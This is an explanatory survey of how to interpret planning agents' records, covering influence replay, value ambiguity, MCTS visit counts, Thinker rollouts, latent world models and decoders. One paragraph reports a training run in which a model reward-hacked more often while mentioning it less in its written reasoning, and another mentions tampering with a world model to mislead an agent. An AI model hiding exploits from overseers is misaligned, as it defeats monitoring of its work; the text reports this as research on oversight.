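Even these explanations have limits. In most of the cases behind the 47 decisions, the trained car hadn't passed through the state on that drive, so the explanation describes what it would have done there. Irfan and colleagues also kept the rest of the log fixed, although a car that had never left the road in episode 435 might have had different experiences afterwards. And the car made no prediction when it chose, so the replay can only identify a past event that changed the values enough to alter the decision.

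The method relies on the table because each update changes only one entry, so the program can replay hundreds of thousands of updates exactly and with little compute. In a neural network, every update changes weights that affect many states at once. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which the influence of one piece of experience spreads. The experience changes the starting point for all later updates, and it changes the policy, which changes the experience the agent collects next. Dreamer's imagined rollouts should spread their influence in both ways, since the policy chooses the actions in them.

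Liu and colleagues developed a formula to estimate this influence without retraining, and tested it on two simulated walking robots by removing batches of data and training again. The correlation between the estimated and real effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, where 1 would be perfect. An older method's correlations were 0.06 and 0.14. The tests covered only two consecutive rounds of training, far fewer than a full run, and measured influence on overall performance rather than on a particular action. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) does score each record by its influence on a chosen action, but only within a single round. With current methods, an engineer investigating a deep network's left turn could get a list of possible causes from the training log, but most of them would probably be wrong.

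### Two futures with the same value

An inspector who has only the finished value function, with no training log, cannot always work out what future the agent expected. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that if a decision problem has more than one optimal policy, no method applied after training can reliably recover the expected future from the values. The paper calls this problem value ambiguity.

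Their proof uses a problem with two decisions in a row and no discounting.

| State | Action a₀ | Action a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | Go to s₁, reward 0 | Go to s₂, reward 0 |
| s₁ | End, reward 2 | End, reward 1 |
| s₂ | End, reward 1 | End, reward 2 |

An agent can collect 0 + 2 = 2 either by taking a₀ twice, passing through s₁, or by taking a₁ twice, passing through s₂. Both routes are optimal, so the value of the start is 2 whichever one the agent follows. Someone who sees only that value can't tell whether the agent expects to visit s₁ or s₂.

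The example depends on an exact tie, but information can be lost without one. At the junction, a value of 7.0 fitted both a harmless route and a reckless one. If the inspector knew that going left could end only in a delivery worth +10 or a collision worth −20, they could work out the probability of a collision, p, because 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 7 only when p = 10%. Real problems usually have far more than two outcomes, so the value alone usually isn't enough to work out their probabilities.

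An inspector with the whole table of Q values and a map of the problem can predict more than one with a single Q value. After the agent in the proof takes a₀, the map shows that it is in s₁, where the table gives 2 for a₀ and 1 for a₁, so it will take a₀ again. This shows where the agent will go, but its values don't always reflect that path. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience, and it stopped taking cards too early because its values exaggerated the risk of going over 21. Playing the agent forward in the real game would show the early stopping but not the exaggerated risk. Yau and colleagues found the exaggeration using a "belief map", a second record of expected future states that the agent has to learn alongside its values.

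Sometimes a policy may have no single expected future, such as a particular checkmate it is aiming for. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to a 100% chance of winning. In one game, their small transformer could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. Both moves fell into the highest range of values. The network also has no memory of its previous moves, so it might switch between winning lines from turn to turn and occasionally end up with a draw.

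The theorem is about values, and Yau and colleagues state that they aren't trying to understand the internal computations that produce them. This makes no difference for tabular Dyna-Q, which contains only its table and its model. But a neural network passes its input through many layers before it outputs a value, and the proof doesn't rule out two networks that both output 2 while their activations represent different futures.

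Some evidence suggests that chess networks hold more information than they output. Miłosz and colleagues cite studies of Leela's networks that found signs of look-ahead to future moves. In some puzzles, the winning move was prominent in the middle layers before the final layer replaced it with a safer one. An inspector couldn't detect this from the chosen move or its value, and would need a probe to read it from the activations. The inspector would then need a causal test, like the one Bush and colleagues ran on their Sokoban agent, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

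## Does the recorded search decide the action?

A planner's log can also contain predictions that made no difference to the agent's action. In tree search, at least, the link between log and action is definite, because the program chooses by visit count and the log includes the counts. Anyone who has the counts, the temperature and the random draw can recompute the action. At the junction, left has five visits and right has three. If an engineer swaps these counts just before the final step, the robot goes right.

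If an engineer swaps the search's visit counts for left and right, the agent goes the other way. The record therefore contains the last step in causing the action, unlike the record of a planner that only runs alongside a reactive policy. But swapping a reactive policy's output probabilities for left and right also reverses its action, and those two probabilities don't explain the choice. A search record explains more only if the predictions in it shaped the visit counts.

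There is some reason to doubt that the recorded search decides the action. The policy prior and the value network both shape the visit counts, and neither runs the world model forward. If all eight of the robot's simulations had returned the same value, the search would have given no evidence about which action was better. The selection formula would still have given left five or six visits, because the prior favours it. In the recorded search, left got five. An inspector might read the deliveries in that tree as the robot's reasons for going left, when it would have gone left without them.

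### How hard the prior pulls

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what a search of this kind is approximating. They showed that its visit shares follow the solution to an optimisation problem, which is to find the probabilities y that maximise

Σ y(a) × Q(a) − λ × Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / y(a))

The first sum rewards putting probability on actions with high mean values. The second is a standard measure of how far y has moved from the prior P, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number λ sets the price of moving away from the prior:

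λ = c × √N / (N + number of actions)

where N is the number of simulations. The solution is

y(a) = λ × P(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A follow-up, *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), gives a neat way to understand this. The solution is the set of probabilities at which every action has the same search score, so the search has no reason to prefer one over another.

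At the junction, λ is 1.25 × √8 / 11 = 0.32 and α is 1.12. With the placeholder of 0.5 for waiting, the solution is 57% for left, 38% for right and 5% for waiting. The robot's visits match this closely for such a short search. They split 55%, 36% and 9% when each action gets one extra visit, which Grill and colleagues add to avoid dividing by zero.

Left has a higher probability than right, despite its lower mean value (0.78 against 0.87), because its prior is twice as high. The prior loses influence as the search continues because λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. If the means stayed fixed, left and right would be equally probable at about 74 simulations, and after 800 the solution would be 74% for right and 25% for left. In a real search the means would also change. Left's would approach 0.90, its true value under the robot's model, and the robot would go left because of its predictions.

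A log of eight simulations and a log of 800 can look alike but deserve quite different amounts of trust. The prior may have determined the action after eight simulations, whereas after 800 the action depends mostly on the recorded values, some of which are themselves estimates from the value network.

Visit counts also respond slowly to new results. Grill and colleagues point out that a search may find a very good position late and need many more simulations before the counts reflect it. They proposed that the agent draw its action from the exact solution instead. They wanted to improve performance, especially with few simulations, but the change would also help an inspector. The mean values would enter the selection rule directly, so even a result from the last simulation could affect the action.

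### Switching the search off

Removing search is a more direct way to test whether it matters. Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero on eight tasks. Five were games: Ms. Pac-Man, Hero, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man. The other three involved controlling simulated bodies: Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid. They compared five variants of MuZero on a scale where 0% is an untrained network's score and 100% is full MuZero's.

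| Variant | Look-ahead behind the policy's training targets | Chooses actions in training | Chooses actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | One step | Search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Search | Policy network | 90.3% |
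| Learn+Data+Eval (full MuZero) | Full search | Search | Search | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search gave the policy network better targets to imitate, which helped most in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, and led the agent into more useful situations to learn from, which helped most in the other five tasks. Searching when choosing an action raised the median from 90.3% to 100%, but the gain was small in most tasks and large only in Acrobot and Go.

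More search didn't reliably improve the agents' scores. When Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained agents 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score across seven of the tasks was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. They suggest that errors in the learned model may have built up.

These results support the doubt that the recorded search decides the action. In six of the eight tasks, the policy network alone would have done nearly as well, so most of the logged searches might have only returned the action the network had already selected.

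He and colleagues found a larger benefit from search. They trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft gently) and Breakout. In all three, the agents scored substantially higher throughout training when they searched than when they drew actions straight from the policy network. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since He and colleagues suggest that the policy networks in the earlier study may have been close to optimal by the end, leaving little for search to improve.

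Some of the improvement in score with search could come from the value network, which the search also uses, rather than from the predicted events. He and colleagues tested this by replacing the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the learned model. With enough simulations, search still improved slightly on the prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. In Breakout it no longer beat the prior.

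They also tried removing the prior's guidance, so that the search treated every action as equally promising. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, searching with the learned model then failed completely. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with one that tried every action in turn and chose the action with the highest value. This search did far worse than the policy network alone, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, probably because the value network makes larger errors on actions the agent rarely takes. The search often needs the prior to reach a sensible answer, not just to save time, so the prior is a large part of the explanation for the action.

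The most striking evidence that search affects an agent's actions comes from Go on a full-size board. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports Elo ratings for AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned entirely from games against itself. It scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

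These agents are all old, and networks that play without search have improved. The chess network of Miłosz and colleagues fails about one in twenty of its test puzzles, which leaves little for search to correct on them. A current agent may depend on its search less than AlphaGo Zero did, or more than MuZero did in Cheetah.

Scores are also an indirect measure of whether search decides the action. A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, so search could keep the network's choice on nearly all of them and still win the game by correcting one disastrous mistake. It could also change the move constantly without affecting the score, if the options are equally good.

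### Counting the choices that search overturns

For each decision, the log should give the network's prior for each action and the final visit counts. If the action with the highest prior isn't the one with the most visits, the search has overturned the network's first choice. An engineer can use a complete log to calculate the overturn rate, which is the share of decisions in which this happens. If the agent adds random noise to its priors, the log needs the values from before the noise was added.

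At the junction, left had both the highest prior and the most visits, so the search did not overturn the prior. Across all possible outcomes of the eight simulations, right gets more visits than left only if the model's first two sampled trips down the left-hand corridor both end in collisions, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. In another 18% of searches, the two actions tie at four visits each. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the higher prior, it follows the prior 99% of the time.

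Here the prior happens to be right, since left has the highest expected value under the robot's model. But with so few simulations, the logged search follows the prior 99% of the time, so it provides little protection when the prior is wrong.

A low overturn rate can also result from successful training. MuZero trains its policy network to imitate its searches, so the network learns to make the choice that the search would have made. The rate should then fall even if the search can still correct a bad prior. A search that relies on an inaccurate model may also overturn good choices, so a high rate isn't always a good sign.

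The average may also hide the decisions an inspector cares about. If search overturns only 3% of a delivery robot's choices, it is still important if nearly all of those choices are made near pedestrians. Those decisions are the obvious ones to read first, because the robot would have acted differently without search. For the other 97%, the log doesn't show whether the predictions mattered, so the inspector has to change a prediction and see whether the action changes.

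### Editing a prediction

Suppose an engineer reruns the robot's search with one prediction changed, keeping everything else the same where possible. In that rerun, any further trips down the left-hand corridor end in delivery unless the edit specifies otherwise.

| Edit | Visits to left | Visits to right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Left |
| The collision in simulation 4 becomes a delivery | 6 | 2 | Left |
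| The delivery in simulation 8 becomes a collision | 5 | 3 | Left |
| Every sampled trip to the left ends in a collision | 3 | 5 | Right |
| The value network's first estimate for left is 0 instead of 0.90 | 1 | 7 | Right |

The fourth edit is good evidence that the predictions recorded in the search can change the action, even in a search this short. When the model predicts only collisions on the left, the robot goes right, against its prior.

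The third edit is more worrying. The robot predicts a second collision in its last simulation, which lowers left's mean from 0.78 to 0.58. It still goes left, because it chooses by visit count and the simulation adds one visit whatever its outcome. An inspector would find the collision in the log and reasonably assume that the robot had taken it into account. The selection rule that Grill and colleagues propose would do so, lowering the probability of going left from 57% to 41% and making right the most likely action at 53%.

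In the last row, a single bad estimate from the value network makes the robot go right, by seven visits to one. The search overturns the prior without sampling any trips down the left-hand corridor, so no predicted event there influenced the choice. The overturn rate would still count this as a success for search. A log should therefore mark which results came from sampled outcomes and which from the value network.

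An engineer running this test has to make the edit while the search is running. Editing the finished tree would not show whether the predictions mattered, because changing a mean value there has no effect on the action, and changing a visit count alters the action's probability by simple arithmetic. The engineer also has to keep the same random seed, because different random draws could change the action and the change could be wrongly attributed to the edit.

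Edits are more useful if they should change the action. If an edit makes the search predict a collision with a pedestrian on the robot's chosen route and the robot still goes that way, either the search isn't controlling the action or the reward for avoiding pedestrians is too small. The recorded scores would help to distinguish these explanations. If the route's mean value barely falls after the edit, the problem is probably the reward, but if it falls a long way and the robot still takes the route, the search has too little influence.

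### When the agent learns how to use its rollouts

In all of these searches, a programmer wrote the rule that turns predictions into an action. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes an agent that has to learn this rule itself. Before each real action, the agent takes 19 imagined steps in a learned world model. At each step, it chooses which action to imagine and whether to return to the present state and start a new rollout. The program forces a return when a rollout gets longer than five steps.

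After each imagined step, the agent receives a summary of the tree so far. For each available action, the summary includes the number of visits, the mean return and the best return of any rollout that began with it. On the twentieth step, the agent's network chooses a real action. No formula connects the summary to that choice, and the agent can learn to ignore the model if planning doesn't help.

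The world model's predicted states can be turned into pictures, so a person can watch each imagined future. In one Sokoban position that Chung and colleagues illustrate, the agent imagined four reasonable plans for pushing the boxes, then followed the third for its next five moves. They write that it "likely" did so because that plan had a high predicted return. They could have checked this explanation if the agent had used a fixed selection rule.

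Their statistics suggest that the guess is usually right. Over 20,000 Sokoban decisions, most of the agent's real actions were the ones with the most visits or the highest returns, and the best return predicted its choice better than the mean return or the visit count. They argue that relying on the best return is more sensible than relying on visits alone, since imagining a poor plan many times doesn't improve it. In some decisions, though, the agent acted against its own rollouts, and the log doesn't show why.

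There is also causal evidence that the rollouts affect performance. When Chung and colleagues replaced the imagined actions with random ones, performance in Sokoban fell significantly. They also found that the full agent's median score across 57 Atari games was 261% of a human's, compared with 160% for its base policy, a network trained to imitate the agent's choices without using rollouts.

The effect of planning on the score varied widely from game to game. In Chopper Command, planning raised the score from 43,691 to 843,973. In Bank Heist it made almost no difference (1,531 for the base policy and 1,529 for the full agent), and in Asterix it lowered the score from 238,993 to 85,254. An inspector who learned to trust the rollouts in Chopper Command would have no good reason to trust them in Bank Heist, even though the program and log format are the same.

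The agent can act against its rollouts partly because it also receives the world model's latent state. Chung and colleagues think the agent probably uses this state, though they didn't investigate how. Suppose a robot built like Thinker imagined four trips to the left, saw a collision in each, and went left anyway. Its log would be accurate and easy to read, but the reason for the action might be in the latent state.

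The agent may also imagine something in order to avoid it. In Breakout, it sometimes misses the ball in its imagination and then hits it in the real game. A reader of the log can't be sure whether a rollout was a plan, a warning or something the agent disregarded. The engineer can still run an edit test by changing the returns in the summary just before the real action. This is more informative than changing the visit counts in MuZero, because nothing in this agent's program guarantees the result.

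A language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts raises the same difficulty. The text may list options and their predicted outcomes, much like a planning record, but no fixed rule ties it to the action, and training can change one without the other. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of these exploits that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its exploits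 about as often as before.

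## Can a person read the outcomes the agent predicted?

A language model's written reasoning is easy to read but may not determine what the model does. In a tree search, the visit counts determine the action, but the states in the tree are often long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person.

### Four kinds of predicted state

AlphaZero's record is the easiest to read because the program has the rules of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that it uses them to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves, and stop a rollout when the game ends. Every node in the tree is therefore a position that could arise in a real game. A chess player could set one up on a board and judge whether AlphaZero's evaluation of it makes sense.

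Few problems outside games come with exact rules. Without them, a designer can choose a short list of named quantities and have the world model predict only those. One agent for the strategy game Tug of War works this way. For the delivery robot, the list might include its position and its distance from the nearest cart. A person could read the record, but it would leave out anything the designer didn't think of, such as a wet floor.

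Some world models predict images, including NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos and the model in Thinker. Others predict only latent states and have no decoder to turn them into images. These include the models in MuZero and in TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control tasks such as moving a robot's joints.

Here is how the same predicted collision might appear in each kind of record.

| Predicted state | Entry for a collision in the left-hand corridor |
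|---|---|
| Computed from known rules | Robot and cart both on square (4, 2); trip over; reward −20 |
| Hand-chosen quantities | Distance to nearest cart: 0 m; parcel delivered: no; reward −20 |
| Image | A picture of a cart against the robot's bumper; reward −20 |
| Latent state, no decoder | (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, …); reward −20 |

From the last entry, an inspector would know that the robot predicted something bad on the left, but not what.

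### Value equivalence

MuZero's training takes a moment from a past game, encodes it as a latent state, and runs the model forward through the next five actions that the agent really took. The loss is

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

summed over the starting point and those five steps, plus a small penalty on large weights. The targets are the real rewards, the later result, and the visit shares from the agent's searches. No term compares the latent state with what the agent went on to see.

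A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if it correctly predicts the total reward that a policy, or way of behaving, would earn in that environment from the same starting state. He et al. define this formally by requiring the model to assign the correct value to every policy in a chosen set. If that set contains every deterministic policy, perfect planning in the model finds the best possible actions, whatever the model's states look like.

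Suppose people also walk down the left-hand corridor, and the robot's designer has set the reward for hitting anything at −20, after which the trip ends. Hitting a cart and hitting a person then have the same value under every policy, so a value-equivalent model can represent both with the same latent state. If it does, no decoder could distinguish them, and someone reading the record could not see that the designer had made a serious mistake by giving both collisions the same reward.

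Designers accept this because predicting images, according to He and colleagues, takes a large network and a lot of training, much of it spent on details that don't affect the task.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The predicted latent state must match the encoding of what really happens next, and different real states must have different latent states. The robot's merged collisions would fail the second condition. Both conditions are necessary, because a model can make its latent states easy to predict by leaving out information. If an encoder turned every observation into the same vector, every prediction would be correct, but a person couldn't use the record to tell one outcome from another.

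### What MuZero's imagined states look like

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder in five games. They added the decoder's drawing errors to the training loss, so training could also make the latent states easier to draw. They compared each agent with one trained without a decoder.

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
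|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

In Go, a lead of 89 rating points corresponds to winning about five games in eight. The decoder probably didn't cause this lead, because the Go rating varied between 919 and 1,131 with no clear trend when Guei and colleagues changed the settings of the extra training terms. The decoder seems not to have noticeably weakened the agent, which agrees with an earlier test by Hamrick and colleagues. The networks were small and trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so the result might not hold for a full-strength MuZero.

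The decoder produced good pictures in the board games. From the current position, it put the stones in the right places, and the predicted boards stayed clear for the first few moves but were blurry by the twentieth. It did worse in the video games. Even from the current screen, it left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Its pictures of predicted states roughly followed the real game for five steps and then became much worse, possibly because the model was run only five steps forward during training.

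Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole search tree from Gomoku, and some of its positions were impossible. In one, a player had put a stone on an occupied point. In another, Black had already won, but the search continued and White also completed a row of five. The decoded images of these positions were blurry.

MuZero's search allows illegal moves by design. It checks legality only for the move it is about to play, and relies on the network to give illegal moves a low prior deeper in the tree. The search also continues past the end of an imagined game. Guei and colleagues found more positions past the end when the real game was nearly over and when the search was larger.

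White's late row of five did not change the value, which still indicated a win for Black. To see how long this lasts, Guei and colleagues ran the model for 100 steps past the end of each of 500 games. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps. Training encourages this, although Guei and colleagues call it surprising. Schrittwieser and colleagues treated the end of a game as a state that the game never leaves, so that the network would learn to keep predicting the same result.

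So a planner can choose well even when its predictions describe the future incorrectly. The position with two winning rows could never occur, but the value attached to it was right. An inspector shouldn't conclude from an impossible position in the log that the move was a mistake, or from a run of good moves that the predicted positions were accurate. In Gomoku, a program could replay each branch under the real rules and mark the impossible positions. This check isn't available for a corridor full of carts, because nobody has a set of rules for what can happen there.

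Averaging also reduces the effect of false predictions, more in some games than in others. In Go, the average of 15 successive value estimates was much closer to its target than a single estimate. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. Even with averaging, the agents played worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man once the search reached thousands of simulations.

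### Predictions about rejected actions are the least accurate

In experiments by He and colleagues, MuZero's model predicted rewards less accurately for behaviour that was unusual for the agent. They tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and found this pattern in all three tasks.

The pattern seemed to get stronger with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied. Predictions for the agent's own behaviour were nearly perfect over short sequences but got worse over longer ones, so MuZero's model is not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

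Predictions about the options an agent rejects are hard to interpret, because these are mostly options it rarely takes. Suppose the delivery robot has gone left on hundreds of trips and right on only a handful. If the record shows a low score for going right, the right-hand corridor may be bad, or the model may have been trained on too few trips there to predict well. A log should therefore include how often the agent has taken similar actions before.

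Unfamiliar states are also harder to read. Guei and colleagues ran their trained decoders on games from the beginning of training, when the agents played very differently. The decoded boards had blurry, misplaced stones, and the decoded video game images were missing whole objects.

### Planners that search in embedding space

The same problem now affects robots in the real world. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, that controls a robot arm using the latent states (usually called embeddings) of a large video network. A separate network, trained on about 62 hours of robot video, predicts how the embedding will change when the arm moves.

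A person gives the planner a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in the right place. The planner then looks for actions that minimise

‖predicted embedding − embedding of the goal photograph‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two embeddings, number by number. Each embedding has 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers. The score in the log is therefore a distance with no natural unit. MuZero's record at least includes predicted rewards, and so can TD-MPC2's, since it plans with a learned value function.

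To find the best actions, the planner tries 800 random candidates, keeps the ten with the lowest distances, and draws the next 800 from around those ten. After ten rounds, it chooses the average of the final distribution. An engineer who logged every candidate would have 8,000 predictions for one movement of the arm, but the movement the robot made might not be among them. The engineer would need to run the model once more on the chosen action to record its predicted outcome.

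In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a larger successor to these planners, with 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given a single photograph of the goal, it succeeded on a real arm in 67% of attempts to grasp an object and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere.

Planning with a video generator would produce a more readable record, but it did badly in the one direct comparison in *V-JEPA 2*. With Cosmos as the video generator, the planner took four minutes to choose each action and never succeeded in picking up a cup and placing it. With V-JEPA 2-AC, it took 16 seconds per action, tried ten times as many candidates, and succeeded in 80% of attempts. The comparison dates from 2025 and was apparently the first use of Cosmos to control a robot, so better video planners may narrow the gap.

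### Does a decoded picture show what the planner used?

A planner that searches over embeddings has no built-in way to turn them into images, so researchers usually train a decoder afterwards. This leaves the agent unchanged, whereas training the two together can alter what the agent learns. Guei and colleagues visualized the predictions of a MuZero agent trained with a decoder, and a standard MuZero agent's predictions may be harder to turn into images.

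But a decoder added afterwards has no part in the decision. *LePlanner* (2026), which presents a planner of this kind, states that no action depends on its decoder. The robot's action depends on the embedding, so altering the picture decoded from it would not change the action. The picture can also leave out information that is in the embedding or add details that are not.

The ball is probably missing in Breakout because the decoder left it out. An agent can hardly average 359 points without keeping track of the ball, so its latent states very likely contain the ball's position in some form. But the decoder learned by reducing its average error over a picture of 96 × 96 = 9,216 pixels, and the ball covers only a few of them. Leaving it out would add little to that error, even though the ball is the most important object on the screen.

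A more powerful decoder draws better pictures but may add details the planner didn't predict. Zholus and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates detail beyond what is in the embeddings. In their training set-up, the embeddings cover one video frame in four, and the decoder has to make up the three in between. The finished video is smooth, so a viewer could easily assume that the planner predicted all of the motion. *V-JEPA 2* uses a simple decoder that draws each frame separately, without random sampling. This is better for inspection because the decoder can't invent movement between frames, although its backgrounds are blurry.

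*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) separates three sources of error in a wrong picture: the encoder may misrepresent the scene, the dynamics model may predict the wrong change, and the decoder may render the result badly. Early errors carry through to the later stages, and the final picture can still look plausible.

An engineer can narrow down the source of an error by running the same decoder on both the embedding of what really happened and the predicted embedding. In one example from *V-JEPA 2*, the decoded prediction put a cup slightly lower than in the real video. The decoder had reconstructed the real frames well from their embeddings, so the error came from the prediction.

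*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) turns this comparison into a measurement. Its decoder outputs physical quantities, such as angles, instead of pictures. The error that belongs to the world model is

E_excess = E_pred − E_repr

where E_pred is the decoder's error on predicted embeddings and E_repr its error on embeddings of real observations. If a decoder's error in locating a cart is 0.05 on real observations and 0.40 on predictions, the world model accounts for 0.35 of it.

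As that paper's title indicates, accuracy one step ahead is a poor guide to how well an agent plans. Zholus and colleagues found that errors measured over nine predicted steps were strongly related to planning success. An inspector should therefore check the whole rollout, because a convincing first picture is weak evidence that the agent plans well.

What an inspector can conclude from a flaw in a predicted image depends on the quality of the decoder. *LePlanner* trains a separate decoder for each task. In a simple two-room navigation task, the decoder reproduces real images almost perfectly, so an error in a predicted image must come from the world model. In a block-pushing task, the decoder is good enough to show where the block is, but blur in its images isn't evidence of an error in the world model.

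Even an accurate picture doesn't show which parts of it affected the planner's choice. V-JEPA 2-AC's score adds up differences across the whole embedding, so both the cup's position and a shadow on the table could affect it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) concludes from its own decoder only that, if the pictures are recognisable, the planner's failures are less likely to come from a complete loss of visual information. To find out whether the planner used information about the cup, an engineer would have to change the part of the embedding that represents the cup and see whether the ranking of the actions changes.

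Pictures are more informative when compared in pairs. *V-JEPA 2* compares two imagined rollouts with the same arm movements, one with the gripper closed and one with it open. The cup moves with the arm in the first and stays still in the second. The same decoder produced the pictures of both rollouts, so the difference between them is good evidence about what the model predicts. At the junction, an inspector could likewise compare pictures of going left with and without a cart in the corridor.

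Reading the predicted outcomes does not help if the world model is compromised. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can tamper with a world model so that its imagined outcomes mislead the agent.

### Alternatives to drawing

An engineer can avoid invented detail by looking up recorded images instead of generating new ones. *UniJEPA* (2026) retrieves the stored images whose embeddings are closest to the predicted embedding. But the collection may contain nothing like the prediction. If the robot has never hit a cart, the closest match to a predicted collision might be a harmless scene with a cart nearby. The log should include the distance between the predicted embedding and its match, so that a reader can see when the match is poor.

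Another approach is to give the embeddings some physical meaning during training. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) aligns them with measured physical states to improve planning. If the alignment also holds for predicted embeddings, an inspector could read off a predicted position in numbers and compare it with a measurement.

A log could also mark doubtful predictions. *MEND* (2026) presents a detector that looks for parts of a predicted embedding that don't resemble valid ones, and it works without labeled errors. For predictions one step ahead, the fifth of the parts that it ranked most suspicious contained about a third of the total error. That is more than the 20% expected by chance, but most of the error was in parts that it ranked lower.

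All of these methods start from a single predicted embedding, and this is a serious limitation when the outcome is uncertain. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA both make one prediction for each action, and their training minimises the absolute error. Suppose one number in the embedding is a after a safe delivery and b after a collision. At the junction, the expected error of predicting x is

0.9 × |x − a| + 0.1 × |x − b|

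which is lowest at x = a. The same is true of every number in the embedding. A perfectly trained model of this kind would therefore predict a safe delivery and nothing else. Its decoded picture would be sharp, with no sign of the 10% chance of a collision. With squared error, the best prediction would be a blend, 0.9a + 0.1b, which might decode to a faint or distorted cart.

*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) shows this merging in decoded pictures. In an environment where the agent teleports at random to one of several places, two models that make single predictions blended the destinations at first. The paper's model draws random samples from a learned distribution, and its pictures kept the destinations separate. A robot with such a model could record the collision as a distinct outcome if it drew enough samples.

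## Can people find an agent's mistakes in its search tree?

Even when people can read every predicted state, they may miss the wrong ones, because a search can produce thousands of states for a single action. Researchers at Oregon State University built an agent that searches over readable states and, in a series of experiments, asked developers, students and gamers to look for its mistakes.

### A tree with 3,000 endings

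The agent plays Tug of War, a strategy game that the group made with the StarCraft II engine. Each player has one base in the top lane and another in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, both players pick a lane and buy buildings there, which produce three types of soldier: marines, banelings and immortals. The soldiers automatically march down the lane and attack whatever they meet. A player wins by destroying either of the enemy's bases.

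*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent chooses what to buy. Each state lists quantities such as the health of each base, the number of buildings, and the number of soldiers of each type in each quarter of a lane. There can be tens of thousands of possible purchases, and an action ranker narrows them to 20 for the agent and 10 for the enemy. A learned world model predicts the state 30 seconds later for each of the 20 × 10 = 200 pairs. From each of those states, the search tries five more purchases for the agent and three for the enemy, which gives 200 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 final states. A value function then estimates the agent's chance of winning from each one.

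To score a purchase a, the agent assumes that the enemy will always make the most damaging reply:

score(a) = min over b, max over a′, min over b′ of V(a, b, a′, b′)

Here b is the enemy's reply, a′ and b′ are the next pair of purchases, and V is the estimated chance of winning at the end. The agent makes the purchase with the highest score, without using visit counts or a random draw, so anyone with the tree can recompute the action.

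Lam and colleagues argue that this calculation is sound, so any bad choice must come from a bad prediction. People can therefore check the predictions one at a time without following the whole calculation. This is easier but still slow, because the tree behind one purchase has 3,200 predicted states. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost nine hours to read them.

### Four hours with 13 lost games

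Three of the system's main software developers and two designers of the agent spent about four hours together looking for the agent's faults in 13 games that it had lost. Their interface replayed each game and showed the search tree behind any decision, starting with the line of play that the agent rated best.

They soon stopped examining early decisions, where most purchases had about the same estimated chance of winning. Instead, they opened the trees just before a sudden fall in that estimate, or where it differed sharply between purchases. They found several kinds of fault.

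| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A base regains health | The agent's bottom base is almost destroyed in one predicted state and healthier in the next, though bases can't recover |
| Soldiers come from nowhere | The enemy has two immortals but no building that produces them |
| An untouched lane changes | Both players buy only in the top lane, but the number of marines in the bottom lane depends on what they buy |
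| Play continues after a loss | The agent's base has about zero health, but the search goes on and gives the agent a chance of winning |
| Similar states get different forecasts | From two nearly identical states, the value function forecasts a win in the top lane and a win in the bottom lane |

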